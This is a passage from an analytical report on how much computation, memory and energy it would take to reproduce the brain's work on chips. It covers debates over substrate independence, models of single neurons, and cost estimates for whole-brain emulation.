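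That is more than 100 times below Cannell's lower figure of 10 femtojoules. The example shows that this figure isn't a limit set by physics, but it doesn't show how to build a better computer, because nobody can wire a chip or a brain with thick cable. Real chips use 10 to 100 femtojoules because of the compromises their designers have to make, and the match with Cannell's model looks like a coincidence. Gietelink Oldenziel, who judged the contest as a layman, became much more sceptical of Cannell's position and concluded that the tile model was probably invalid.

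Cannell's practical forecast has held up better than his physics. He expected the energy efficiency of chips to improve less than tenfold after 2021. According to the first table of this report, a Rubin does five to seven times as much 8-bit arithmetic per joule as an RTX 4090 from 2022. The forecast could still be right, but only if progress soon slows sharply.

### What brains and chips spend their energy on

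Measurements support Cannell's view that communication takes most of the brain's energy. In *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, Levy and Calvert (2021) calculated that the human cortex uses 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication, 35 times as much.

They also found that a neuron's computation uses about 10⁸ times the ideal minimum. Cannell can treat the same 0.1 watts as nearly optimal because it matches the bottom of his range for synapses. His standard is very different, since his minimum for a single multiplication is already about 300,000 times the Landauer limit.

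How close the brain comes to the physical limit depends heavily on what counts as computation. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) attributed 99.998% of energy use to communication, and predicted that one aspect of the remaining computation comes close to the limit. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) instead treats the whole cortex as a computer working at the limit. In this theory, single protons tunnelling inside ion channels carry out 1.2 × 10²¹ logical operations per second, which would take 3.6 watts at the Landauer limit. That is as much as Levy and Calvert allow for computation and communication combined. Even if protons do move this way, the opening or closing of a channel isn't necessarily a useful step of thought.

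Communication takes an even larger share of the energy on chips. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take about 1.3 million femtojoules. The table compares these figures with those for the brain. The entries for a synaptic event and for the two GPUs are the total power of the brain or chip divided by its number of operations per second.

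| Operation | Energy in joules |
|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at the Landauer limit | 3 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 8-bit multiplication, Cannell's minimum | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Adding two 32-bit numbers on a chip | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| One 8-bit FLOP on a Rubin at peak speed | 1.0 to 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| One 8-bit FLOP on an RTX 4090 at peak speed | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| One synaptic event in the brain | 2 × 10⁻¹³ to 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| One spike in the cortex | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ to 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
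| Fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ |

Rubin, the leading chip of 2026, uses no more energy for an 8-bit FLOP than the brain uses for a synaptic event. If one FLOP is enough to do the work of an event, a Rubin could do the brain's arithmetic on 10 to 13 watts. If each event takes 100 FLOPs, the arithmetic needs about 1 kilowatt. Both figures assume that the chip uses each number many times after fetching it from memory. If it had to fetch a new pair of 32-bit numbers for each of 10¹⁴ events per second, the fetching alone would take 130 kilowatts. So the energy a machine needs depends much more on how often it fetches data from memory than on how efficient its arithmetic is.

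Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, doubt that anyone can yet give the brain's efficiency in FLOP per watt. We would first need a biological counterpart of the FLOP, which they call a BioFlop, and the brain's analogue signals make this hard to define. Comparisons between a FLOP and a synaptic event depend on the assumption that the two do similar work.

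### The electricity bill

In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Byrnes says he had mostly avoided the argument about wires because he didn't think it mattered for the risks from AI. He reasons that even a machine drawing 1,000 times as much power as the brain would use only $2 of electricity an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

At 40 cents, which could also cover cooling and backup power, the bill would be $8. Byrnes originally allowed the machine 10,000 times the brain's power, but lowered this after a reader pointed out that the electricity would cost more than the minimum wage. For an engineer's wage of $60 an hour, an employer could buy 600 kilowatts at 10 cents, or 30,000 times the brain's power. Even Cannell's wasteful GPUs, which use 300 kilowatts to fetch every connection 100 times a second, would need only $30 of electricity an hour.

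The brain's 20 watts also understate the energy a worker needs. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) note in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* that the brain's energy use stays remarkably stable whatever it is doing. A person who works eight hours a day has to power their brain for all 24, so each hour of work takes 60 watt-hours, not counting the rest of the body. A machine's owner, by contrast, can switch it off or give it other work.

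Much larger energy estimates exist for machines that simulate the brain in biological detail. Chiel and colleagues cite a calculation that mimicking the human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. The calculation was based on the energy needs of the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in realistic biological detail. It is evidence that copying the brain's activity this closely is infeasible on present hardware, but it is not evidence that performing the brain's tasks is infeasible.

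Energy does matter for robots, as Cannell argues. A battery that holds 1 kilowatt-hour could run a 20-watt brain for 50 hours but a 20-kilowatt one for only three minutes. A robot could do most of its computing in a data centre over a radio link, but it would still need to react quickly when the connection failed.

Energy also limits how many minds people could run at once. Cannell points out that the world produces less than 5 terawatts of power. If all of it went to machines that use 20 kilowatts each, there could be at most 250 million of them. At 1 kilowatt each there could be 5 billion, and at the brain's 20 watts, 250 billion. People who wanted to run billions of artificial workers would therefore have good reason to make chips more like brains. But a company could run a thousand at 20 kilowatts each on 20 megawatts, a fifth of the power of the 100-megawatt data centre that Nvidia describes.

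## The view that the algorithm cannot be separated from the living tissue

Byrnes, Carlsmith, Dettmers and Cannell disagree about how much hardware thought requires, but they all assume that good enough hardware could do it, whatever its material. Philosophers call this assumption substrate independence, or medium independence. *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026) contrasts computation with digestion, which depends on its medium. A computer that simulates a stomach doesn't break down food, but one that simulates a pocket calculator gives the same answers as the real one. Functionalists, who define a mental state by what causes it and what it causes, think the mind is like the calculator in this respect.

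Their critics think the mind is much more closely tied to living cells. Some argue that a chip can't carry out the brain's computation even in principle. Others argue that it could, but only with an impractical amount of energy and hardware.

### Thinking on a deadline

In 2022 the philosopher Paul Thagard argued that energy undermines substrate independence:

1. Processing information in the real world depends on energy.
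2. Energy depends on the material substrate.
3. So processing information depends on the material substrate.
4. So substrate independence is false.

Defenders of substrate independence often appeal to the Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Any ordinary computer can do the same calculations as any other, given enough time and memory. Thagard objects that the imaginary device has no limits on energy or time. An animal has to recognise a predator before the predator reaches it, using only the energy in the food it can find. He says a neural network made of toilet paper would be useless because it would be too slow and fragile and need too much energy.

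He also rejects a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a brain's neurons with chips one at a time, each chip responding just as the old neuron did. He compares this to artificial hearts: surgeons first implanted the Jarvik heart in 1982, but decades later they still used such devices only as temporary replacements, because of problems with immune rejection, durability and power. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that anyone will convert a living brain to silicon piece by piece, but it matters less for a machine in a data centre, which doesn't have to fit inside a body.

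Thagard admits that his four steps are not strictly deductive, and he doesn't conclude that AI is impossible. By "depends on" he means that changing one thing makes an important difference to the other. The substrate certainly makes an important difference to speed and power, and all the estimates in this debate are consistent with that. But the size of the difference is what matters for feasibility. Thagard cites an estimate by Chris Eliasmith and Terry Stewart that an artificial neural network the size of a human brain would draw half a gigawatt on conventional computers. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $50,000 an hour, far too much for ordinary work. But Cannell's figure for fetching every connection in such a network 100 times a second was 300 kilowatts, less than a thousandth of the power.

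### Why evolution might have tied thought to cells

In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026) makes Thagard's point more exact. She calls a system practically medium independent if some formal description of it accounts for all of the system's observed behavior and people can run that description on a fundamentally different material with the resources they can reasonably expect to have.

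She doubts that any description of the brain meets both. A network of simple artificial neurons runs on chips, but it leaves out the brain's chemistry and learns at a very different rate from an animal. A description that included the chemical signals might explain much more, but she thinks simulating them would take too much computation for even one circuit involved in a cognitive task.

Chirimuuta's explanation for this is evolutionary. She gives the example of a person signalling with a forearm. If the arm can only be up or down, it sends one bit, but if an observer can tell eight angles apart, it sends three. The eight-angle code depends on a joint that bends smoothly, so it is harder to transfer to another object. The up-or-down code works with almost anything but wastes most of what the arm can do. Neurons need a lot of energy, and Chirimuuta argues that evolution would have selected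 against such waste. She therefore expects brains to use as many physical properties of their cells as they can. Computers, by contrast, use few of the physical properties of their parts, and fans keep heat from interfering with those.

This is a good reason to expect that copying the brain's mechanism would take a lot of resources, but it doesn't show that getting the same results another way would too. Three flags, each up or down, carry the same three bits as the arm and need more material, but not an absurd amount. The argument doesn't establish whether a substitute for the brain's mechanism would need a similarly modest increase or a vastly larger one.

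Chirimuuta concludes that human-like artificial general intelligence on digital hardware isn't feasible. She uses "human-like" for a machine that has all human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, and gets them by approximating the brain's own algorithms. She allows that artificial networks may already have an alien form of intelligence. Her conclusion therefore applies to copying the brain or running its algorithm, and leaves open whether a machine could do the brain's tasks in another way.

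### Knowledge that dies with its hardware

In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, introduced a different kind of dependence, which he calls mortal computation. Hinton (2023) explains in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that engineers designed digital computers so that exactly the same program would run on any of them. A trained model is therefore immortal in the sense that it survives the loss of any one machine. Making computers this interchangeable requires precise manufacturing and a lot of energy. A machine that learns could instead use very low-power analog parts and exploit whatever peculiarities they have.

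Suppose a chip has a part that should multiply a signal by an adjustable setting, but a flaw makes the result 10% too large. If the task needs a result of 1 from an input of 1, training will lower the setting to about 0.91. On another chip, where the same part gives results 10% too small, that setting produces only 0.82. A network with billions of such settings probably wouldn't work if they were copied directly to another chip. The new chip would have to be trained to imitate the old one's outputs. Hinton compares this to education, which is slow and painful.

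*The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) describes mortal computation as a trade-off that could save a lot of energy but would prevent anyone from copying a trained network to millions of devices. Analog hardware also changes with use and temperature. According to *Neural Computation Runs on Dissipative Structures Under Cyclic Calibration* (2026), small changes in the parts of early analog computers added up and distorted the results, so the machines needed frequent recalibration. The brain alters its own structure whenever it computes, whereas the silicon in a digital machine stays almost the same after years of work.

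Hinton thinks the comparison favours digital machines. Thousands of copies of one model can each study different data, then share what they have learned by averaging the changes to their connection strengths. People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections. Digital machines can also train with backpropagation, the standard method of working out how each connection contributed to an error. It scales better than any method yet found for analog hardware. *Frontiers of AI*, justunsix's notes from attending a talk Hinton gave in Toronto in 2025, records his conclusion that digital computation is preferable if the energy is available.

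Mortal computation is a serious obstacle to copying a particular person. Someone who recorded the strength of every synapse but not the peculiarities of each cell might get a network that didn't work. It is much less of an obstacle to running the brain's learning algorithm, because a machine can acquire its own knowledge. People with very different wiring learn arithmetic, so arithmetic can't depend on the quirks of any one brain, though it could still depend on something all brains share and chips lack.

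### One process at many scales

In *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, the neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru propose that brains and chips share too little for the usual idea of an algorithm to apply to both. Their view, which they call biological computationalism, is mainly about consciousness, but it starts from three claims about how brains compute. Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026) sets out these claims.

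Proponents of this view argue that brain computation is a hybrid of discrete events, such as spikes, and continuously varying voltages and chemical concentrations. They also argue that it has no level at which the algorithm stops and the hardware starts. A programmer can ignore a computer's transistors, but in the brain, ion channels, dendrites, circuits and whole-brain activity all affect one another. The brain's shortage of energy also shapes how it represents things and learns. Keeping the levels separate would take too much energy, so the brain reuses the same processes at several levels. *Is the mind a program?*, a forum essay, adds that a new mechanism usually evolves by taking over parts of older ones, so it never becomes a separate module.

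Some neurons never spike. They pass on a smoothly varying voltage, which experiments in the 1990s found can carry more bits per second than a train of spikes. Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism* describes how an enzyme called protein kinase A slowly builds up a record of how a neuron's activity compares with that of the cells it signals to. When the record reaches a certain point, the whole network changes its behavior. If this account is right, a chemical process inside a cell is a step in the network's computation, and a model that includes only spikes would miss it.

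Milinkovic and his colleagues also measured how closely fine-grained brain activity is tied to large-scale patterns. The link was stronger during wakefulness than during deep sleep or under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon, though ketamine sometimes left it unchanged or strengthened it. These results suggest that interaction between scales matters for being awake, but not that a program can't calculate it. Milinkovic's own research uses computer models that span several scales.

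Milinkovic and Aru leave open that a nonliving machine made of some new material might be conscious if it computed in the same hybrid way. They also don't deny that digital systems can become more capable. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, likewise treat consciousness and intelligence as separable in principle. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) makes the bolder claim that metabolism is part of what makes something a cognitive process. By that definition, ordinary computers don't think, though they might still do the same work as something that does.

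### Different steps, same function

Chirimuuta made an earlier version of her argument in *The case against medium independence* (2024), on The Brains Blog. The functionalists Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini replied there that she had shown only that the brain's way of carrying out a computation depends on its medium, which is true of every physical way of carrying out a computation. The computation itself can still be independent of the medium, just as a message in Morse code can be sent as flashes or as sounds.

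Their example is integration, which adds up a quantity that changes continuously. An analog machine can integrate in one basic operation, while a digital computer has to use many small steps. Suppose a car accelerates steadily from rest to 20 metres per second over 10 seconds, so that it travels 100 metres. A program that reads the speed at the start of every tenth of a second and adds up the distances gets 99 metres. If it reads the speed every thousandth of a second, it gets 99.99 metres. The analog machine's operation is inseparable from its moving parts, but the program can compute the same distance to any accuracy the user needs.

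The same reply works for neurons that don't spike. Their signals may be continuous, but noise limits how much information they carry, which is why the experimenters could measure it in bits per second. A digital signal can carry the same number of bits. Milinkovic also points out that a dendrite's response depends on its history as well as its latest input, but a program can store whatever part of the history matters. He argues that biological computation has a different structure from a Turing machine's, though he is still working on a formal definition. He hasn't identified a cognitive task that a brain can do and a digital computer can't.

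SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025), a blogger's response to the theory, takes up a neuroscientist's question about why consciousness should need special hardware if motor control doesn't. The brain controls muscles with the same mixture of spikes, chemistry and fields that it uses for everything else, yet digital chips control robots. The question is even harder to answer for cognition.

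Anderson and Piccinini concede much to the other side. They agree that the brain isn't a digital computer, and they believe that consciousness is partly non-computational. They also think digital machines can only simulate the brain's computations, while neuromorphic chips could reproduce them. But an employer who wants a bridge designed has no reason to care whether the computation behind the design was simulated or reproduced.

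Chirimuuta makes a strong case that a machine being possible in principle doesn't make it feasible if it would need a data centre the size of Asia. She also argues that a simplified model of the brain isn't evidence that the brain itself runs a formal program, since scientists can make simplified models of almost anything. This weakens Byrnes's analogies with calculators and games consoles, which had a program to extract because engineers designed them with a clean division between program and hardware. If the brain has no such division, programmers may find no compact algorithm to rewrite for a chip. They would then have to invent their own methods for the brain's tasks, and counting synaptic events would be a poor guide to how much computation those methods need.

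### Evidence about the cost of leaving the tissue

Chirimuuta suggests estimating how much computation it would take to simulate both the chemical and the electrical signals in a neural circuit. This would show whether a faithful copy is physically infeasible or just needs a lot of computation. But a huge estimate wouldn't show that the circuit's task is infeasible, for the same reason that Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s didn't.

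A better test is to add biological detail to a model and see whether it gains abilities. The result would favour the critics if simple models failed at some task at any size but succeeded once they included a particular chemical process, and the functionalists if the extra detail made little difference. Chirimuuta cites one result that favours the functionalists, a 2018 study in which an extremely simplified model of part of the visual cortex did surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. Machines that learned as much as people from as little experience, without imitating cell chemistry, would be stronger evidence for the functionalists, because the chemistry involved in learning is one of the things she says simple models leave out.

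The critics' argument also requires the extra cost to be very large. *Is the mind a program?* says that neuromorphic computers can be 10,000 times as energy-efficient as ordinary processors. Suppose digital chips were at the same disadvantage compared with the brain. A machine that did the brain's work would then draw 200 kilowatts, as much as 80 Rubins with their supporting equipment, and cost about $280 an hour including the price of the chips. That is nearly five times an engineer's wage of $60 an hour, so the machine would fail the test of feasibility, but cheaper chips or better programs might close the gap. The machine would match the engineer's wage if the disadvantage were no more than about 2,000 times.

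## How much of a neuron's detail the algorithm needs

A real neuron does much more than add up its inputs and fire when the total passes a threshold. Its branches produce their own spikes, called dendritic spikes, and its response depends on where and when each input arrives. If the brain's algorithm depends on all this detail, a chip has to reproduce it for billions of cells, and the highest estimates may be right. But if most of it is a by-product of building a computer out of cells, a program can leave that part out.

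### Training a network to copy one neuron

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London (2021), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how hard a neuron is to imitate. They used a detailed computer model of a rat's pyramidal neuron, the main type of large cell in the cortex. The model splits the cell into about 640 compartments and calculates the electric currents in each. They sent random spikes to the model's nearly 1,300 synapses, then trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the cell would fire. Accurate predictions required five to eight layers of simple units, with each layer working on the results of the one before.

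Much of this depth came from NMDA receptors, molecules at synapses that open fully only if a signal arrives while the membrane around them is already excited. Several inputs that reach the same branch together therefore have much more effect than they would separately. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulated cell, a network with a single layer between input and output was enough. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, a separate study, used an artificial network that correctly reproduced an effect of these receptors, in which two weak signals make a cell fire if they arrive close enough together.

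The seven-layer copy performs about 10 million FLOP for each millisecond of the neuron's activity, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If all of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons needed a network like this, the total would be

10¹¹ × 10¹⁰ = 10²¹ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith mentioned the very high total based on this experiment but didn't consider it strong evidence. By his figures, a neuron handles 100 to 10,000 synaptic events per second, so the network performs 10⁶ to 10⁸ FLOP per event, compared with the 1 to 100 he allows.

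Most neurons are simpler than this one. Counting only the 16 billion or so in the cortex lowers the total to 1.6 × 10²⁰.

The network also does more arithmetic than the simulated cell it copies. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulating one compartment with realistic ion channels takes between a few hundred and well over 1,000 FLOP per millisecond. At 1,000 FLOP per millisecond each, 640 compartments need 6.4 × 10⁸ FLOP/s. The extra channels of a cortical cell might raise this to 10⁹ FLOP/s, a tenth of what the network uses.

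In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler and colleagues (2024) suspected that the earlier network needed millions of adjustable numbers because its design was badly suited to imitating neurons. Their model, which has slowly fading memories and combines its inputs in two stages, matched the same simulated cell with fewer than 10,000. If it uses each number for one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, it needs at most 2 × 10⁷ FLOP/s, 500 times less than the deep network. A whole brain of these would take 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 110 Rubins and $400 an hour with 8-bit numbers. Since both models copied the same cell, most of the original figure came from the earlier network's design rather than the cell's complexity.

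The number of layers also depends on how closely the copy has to match the neuron. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes work from 2003 by Poirazi and Mel, who predicted a pyramidal neuron's output with only two layers, one for the dendrites and one for the cell body. Early studies like theirs predicted a neuron's average firing rate, while Beniaguev and his colleagues predicted the timing of each spike. The extra layers matter to the algorithm only if the brain uses that timing.

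Human neurons seem to be harder to copy than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reviews models based on tissue that surgeons removed while treating epilepsy or tumours. At every depth tested, artificial networks predicted a rat neuron's spikes better than a human neuron's. The human model could produce about 25 independent dendritic spikes at once, compared with 14 in the rat model. But this difference is less than twofold, while the totals are uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

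Some special features of human neurons seem to compensate for their size. Signals travel about 30% faster along their dendrites than along a rat's, which helps make up for a longer average path between cells (385 micrometres instead of 262). A program has no such delay to offset. The ability of human neurons to follow faster inputs could matter more to the algorithm. They can follow inputs that vary 400 to 600 times a second, compared with 100 to 200 for rat neurons, so human spikes may carry more information about fast changes.

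### Dendrites as pattern detectors

Jeff Hawkins and Subutai Ahmad (2016), in *Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses*, proposed a much simpler account of what dendritic spikes do. Only a small share of the neurons in the cortex are active at once. Suppose that 2,000 neurons out of 200,000 are active when a person hears a particular note in a tune. A short stretch of dendrite can recognise this pattern with synapses from just ten of the 2,000, by producing a dendritic spike when all ten fire together. If a different random set of 2,000 neurons is active, the chance that it includes all ten is about

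(2,000 ÷ 200,000)¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰.

The detector can also tolerate noise. With 20 synapses and a threshold of ten, it still recognises the note when half of its 20 cells stay silent, and it responds to a random pattern only about twice in 10¹⁵ trials.

Each stretch of dendrite works roughly like a logical AND, because it responds only if enough of its inputs are active together. A neuron has many such stretches, and any one of them can prepare the cell to fire, so together they act as an OR. Hawkins and Ahmad suggest that a prepared neuron fires slightly sooner than its neighbours and silences them, which lets the network predict the next note.

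A program can replace each detector with a counter. Each arriving spike adds one to the count, and the program checks whether the count has reached ten, so each synaptic event takes about two simple operations. Byrnes relied on this kind of theory when he allowed one FLOP per event.

The table compares the ways of imitating a cortical neuron, with the simplifying assumption that all 10¹¹ neurons in the brain are alike.

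| Method | FLOP/s per neuron | Operations per synaptic event | Whole brain, operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | 10¹⁰ | 10⁶ to 10⁸ | 10²¹ |
| Direct simulation of 640 compartments | about 10⁹ | 10⁵ to 10⁷ | about 10²⁰ |
| Spieler and colleagues' model | 2 × 10⁷ | 2,000 to 200,000 | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Hawkins and Ahmad's detectors | 200 to 20,000 | about 2 | 2 × 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ |

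The first three methods reproduce the cell's response, while the last reproduces only what Hawkins and Ahmad think the response is for. But the two accounts of dendrites are closer than they look from the numbers alone. Beniaguev and his colleagues found that their trained networks treated dendrites much like pattern detectors, comparing the inputs with templates spread over space and time.

Shapira and colleagues also describe some dendrites of human neurons as AND gates and the cell body as an OR gate. Another part of the dendrites responds to signals from either of two pathways but not to both together. This is an exclusive OR (XOR), which researchers had thought required a network of several layers. One neuron can therefore do more than the older models allowed, but this adds little to a hardware estimate because a chip can compute an XOR with a handful of transistors.

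Hawkins and Ahmad's model neuron may still leave out something important. They showed that a network of these neurons can learn to predict sequences of symbols, which is much easier than some things brains do, such as inventing quantum mechanics.

### What an exact copy includes

A copy of a neuron's full response must reproduce everything the cell does, even what the rest of the brain doesn't use. Byrnes's simulated calculator is wasteful because it also reproduces unneeded detail.

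Some of a neuron's precision is probably unnecessary. Synapses often fail to release neurotransmitter when a spike arrives, so a cell can respond differently to the same input. For brain emulations, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed ignoring any error smaller than the brain's own variation from one trial to the next. Even that standard may be too strict for a machine that only has to do the brain's tasks, because people with quite different brains can solve the same problem.

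How complex a copy of a neuron must be also depends on the inputs it has to handle. Beniaguev and his colleagues used random spikes, so their network had to predict the cell's response to a vast number of input combinations. A working brain may produce only a small share of these, and a copy that was accurate only for that share might be much simpler.

Chirimuuta's evolutionary argument suggests that some of a neuron's detail matters, and nothing above rules that out. But if a neuron uses a complicated chemical process to recognise a pattern, a program only needs to recognise the pattern, not simulate the chemistry.

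### From worms to people

An emulation has to copy the brain's internal causes, so it can't leave out as much detail. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a human brain ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail. The most detailed simulations track individual atoms and can usually cover only a few billionths of a second. Zanichelli and colleagues think it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for long enough to be useful.

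They consider two more practical levels. The simpler one uses point neurons, which treat the whole cell as a single unit with one voltage and take about 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond. The other divides each neuron into five compartments and lets its synapses briefly strengthen or weaken with use, but neither level can form lasting memories.

The table shows what each level needs to run at natural speed. The mouse and human figures for five compartments come from *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online summary of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025). The other figures are rough calculations. The point-neuron figures are for a program that does arithmetic for a synapse only when a spike arrives and stores one 32-bit number per synapse. The five-compartment figures for the worm and fly are scaled down from the human ones.

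| | Worm | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 300 | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 6,200 | 50 million | about 2 × 10¹¹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Point neurons, FLOP/s | 10⁶ to 10⁷ | 6 × 10⁸ to 6 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10¹¹ to 3 × 10¹² | 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Point neurons, memory | 25 kilobytes | 0.2 gigabytes | 0.9 terabytes | 700 terabytes |
| Five compartments, FLOP/s | 1.5 × 10⁹ | 4.5 × 10¹² | 5 × 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ | about 10¹⁹ |
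| Five compartments, memory | 0.1 megabytes | under 1 gigabyte | 1 to 2 terabytes | 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes |

A simulated fly brain fits easily on one RTX 4090 at either level of detail, and the more detailed version would use about 5% of the card's arithmetic capacity. A simulated human brain of point neurons would need at most 26 Rubins for its 32-bit arithmetic, but about 2,400 to hold its synapses in memory. The 2,400 chips would cost more than $8,000 an hour.

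The extra detail raises the human total by a factor of several thousand, but the compartments account for little of the increase. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a forum memo, estimates the detailed version at 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and attributes 98% of it to synapses, each updated 10,000 times a second. At one spike per second, this is about 80,000 FLOP per synaptic event, nearly all of it used to update synapses while they are inactive.

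A program that updates synapses only when spikes arrive avoids most of this work. The memo's rough calculations, made with the AI model Claude, give an expected speed-up of 10 to 50 times in practice. With 16-bit numbers and an allowance for long-term learning, the requirement falls to between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) gives 1 to 10 million operations per second for each neuron, which implies a similar total of about 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸.

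Skipping silent synapses doesn't reduce the memory they occupy. The memo estimates that an emulation at this level would need 3,000 to 5,000 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 10,000 to 17,000 Rubins. These would cost $36,000 to $61,000 an hour, or 600 to 1,000 times an engineer's wage. The emulation would therefore fail the feasibility test by a wide margin, even though a few companies could afford to run one.

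### Simulations of a whole human brain

Researchers have already run networks of point neurons as large as a human brain. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu et al., 2022; journal version 2024) simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. The simulation ran 65 times slower than real time when the neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, and 119 times slower at 30 times a second. The brain's energy supply allows only far lower rates, which would have been easier to simulate.

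The group's *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes neurons as simple units that fire when their voltage passes a threshold, connected by four types of synapse. The researchers estimated the number of neurons in each small block of tissue, and the connections between blocks, from scans of a living brain, which according to Schons belonged to the project's leader, Jianfeng Feng. No scan of a living person can show individual synapses, so the program had to fill in the detailed wiring from probabilities.

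The team then adjusted the model until its activity resembled brain scans of people judging pictures. The correlation with the scans was above 0.98 in the regions that received the input and 0.75 across the whole cortex. After further training, the model's predictions of people's emotional ratings of the pictures correlated with the real ratings at 0.66. The model was still far from judging pictures as a person does. The researchers had fitted it to the scans, and a much smaller statistical program might have predicted the ratings as well.

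A larger run followed in September 2026, when Feng, Lyu and colleagues (*CerebroSim*, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. The program sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1% of the nodes' peak speed. The arithmetic circuits were idle most of the time because delivering spikes requires many small, scattered memory reads and short messages between nodes. Holding the full model took at least 4,608 nodes, which together have about 2,700 terabytes of memory.

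This model did even less that resembles thought. Its synapses never changed, because the researchers considered the evidence about learning too weak to set the rules for a whole brain. Its neurons fired steadily in a normal resting state and in more irregular clusters in a version meant to represent epilepsy. The researchers hope to use the model to study diseases and screen drugs, but haven't yet done so. Feng and colleagues don't report how fast it runs relative to real time.

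They also tested a version of Izhikevich's trick of regenerating synapses instead of storing them, which cut memory use to 22% of the original. The trick works only if the synapses are random and never change, so a brain that had learned anything would have to store what it had learned.

Simulating neurons in more detail has so far limited researchers to much smaller brains. In 2025 a team used 145,728 nodes of Japan's Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a mouse's cortex, with 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. The simulation used about 8 × 10⁸ FLOP/s per neuron, nearly 3,000 times as much as CerebroSim, although the two may not have run at the same speed.

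An older simulation came closer to performing a recognisable task. In 2021 Yamazaki and colleagues modelled a human-sized cerebellum with 68 billion neurons and tested it on the reflex that keeps the eyes on a moving scene. Its Purkinje cells varied their firing between 50 and 80 spikes a second, within the range seen in animals. The simulation ran 578 times slower than real time.

These projects show that a supercomputer can hold a network the size of a human brain and run it slowly. They can't show how much detail thought requires, because the wiring in their models is mostly guesswork. If a model with random connections doesn't think, the cause could be that its neurons are too simple or that it lacks knowledge.

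### Finding out which details matter

The fruit fly is a better test, because researchers have mapped the wiring of its whole brain. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used this map to build a model of more than 127,000 fly neurons, each represented as a simple point neuron. The model correctly predicted the roles of known circuits for feeding and grooming, so at least some behavior depends more on the wiring than on the details of each cell. But feeding and grooming are short, largely fixed responses, and the model doesn't learn.

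One way to test whether a detail matters is to disable it in a living animal. Drugs that block NMDA receptors impair learning in rats, which shows that the rat's brain uses the receptors but not that every machine needs a copy of them. Similarly, a calculator may stop multiplying when one of its wires is cut, but a laptop doesn't need a copy of that wire to multiply.

A more informative experiment would replace the detail with something simpler. Researchers could build two models from the same fly's wiring, one with NMDA receptors and branching dendrites and one with simple counters in their place. They would fit both to the same recordings, give both the same virtual body and learning rules, and test them on behavior neither had encountered, such as learning to avoid a new smell. If the simple model did worse, the researchers could add units until it matched the detailed one. This would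 show how much extra computation is needed to replace the detail, a figure missing from every estimate of the brain's computing requirements.

Computing power is not an obstacle to this experiment, since even the detailed fly model fits on a gaming graphics card. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the main barrier is a lack of good data, and nobody has recorded every neuron in any animal's brain. It also suggests that a convincing emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within a decade and cost at most a few hundred million dollars.

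A fly can't show which details matter for inventing a theory, so the same replacement has to work on harder tasks too. Researchers can test this in artificial networks without waiting for better recordings. In *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning* (2025), Spyridon Chavlis and Panayiota Poirazi gave networks the restricted, branch-by-branch wiring of dendrites. These networks equalled or beat ordinary ones at classifying several sets of images, with far fewer adjustable numbers. Since ordinary networks can classify the same images, dendrites seem efficient for this task but not necessary. If dendritic networks could learn a reasoning task that ordinary networks of any size couldn't, that would be evidence that thought needs dendrites.

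## How much the brain stores, and how fast a chip can fetch it

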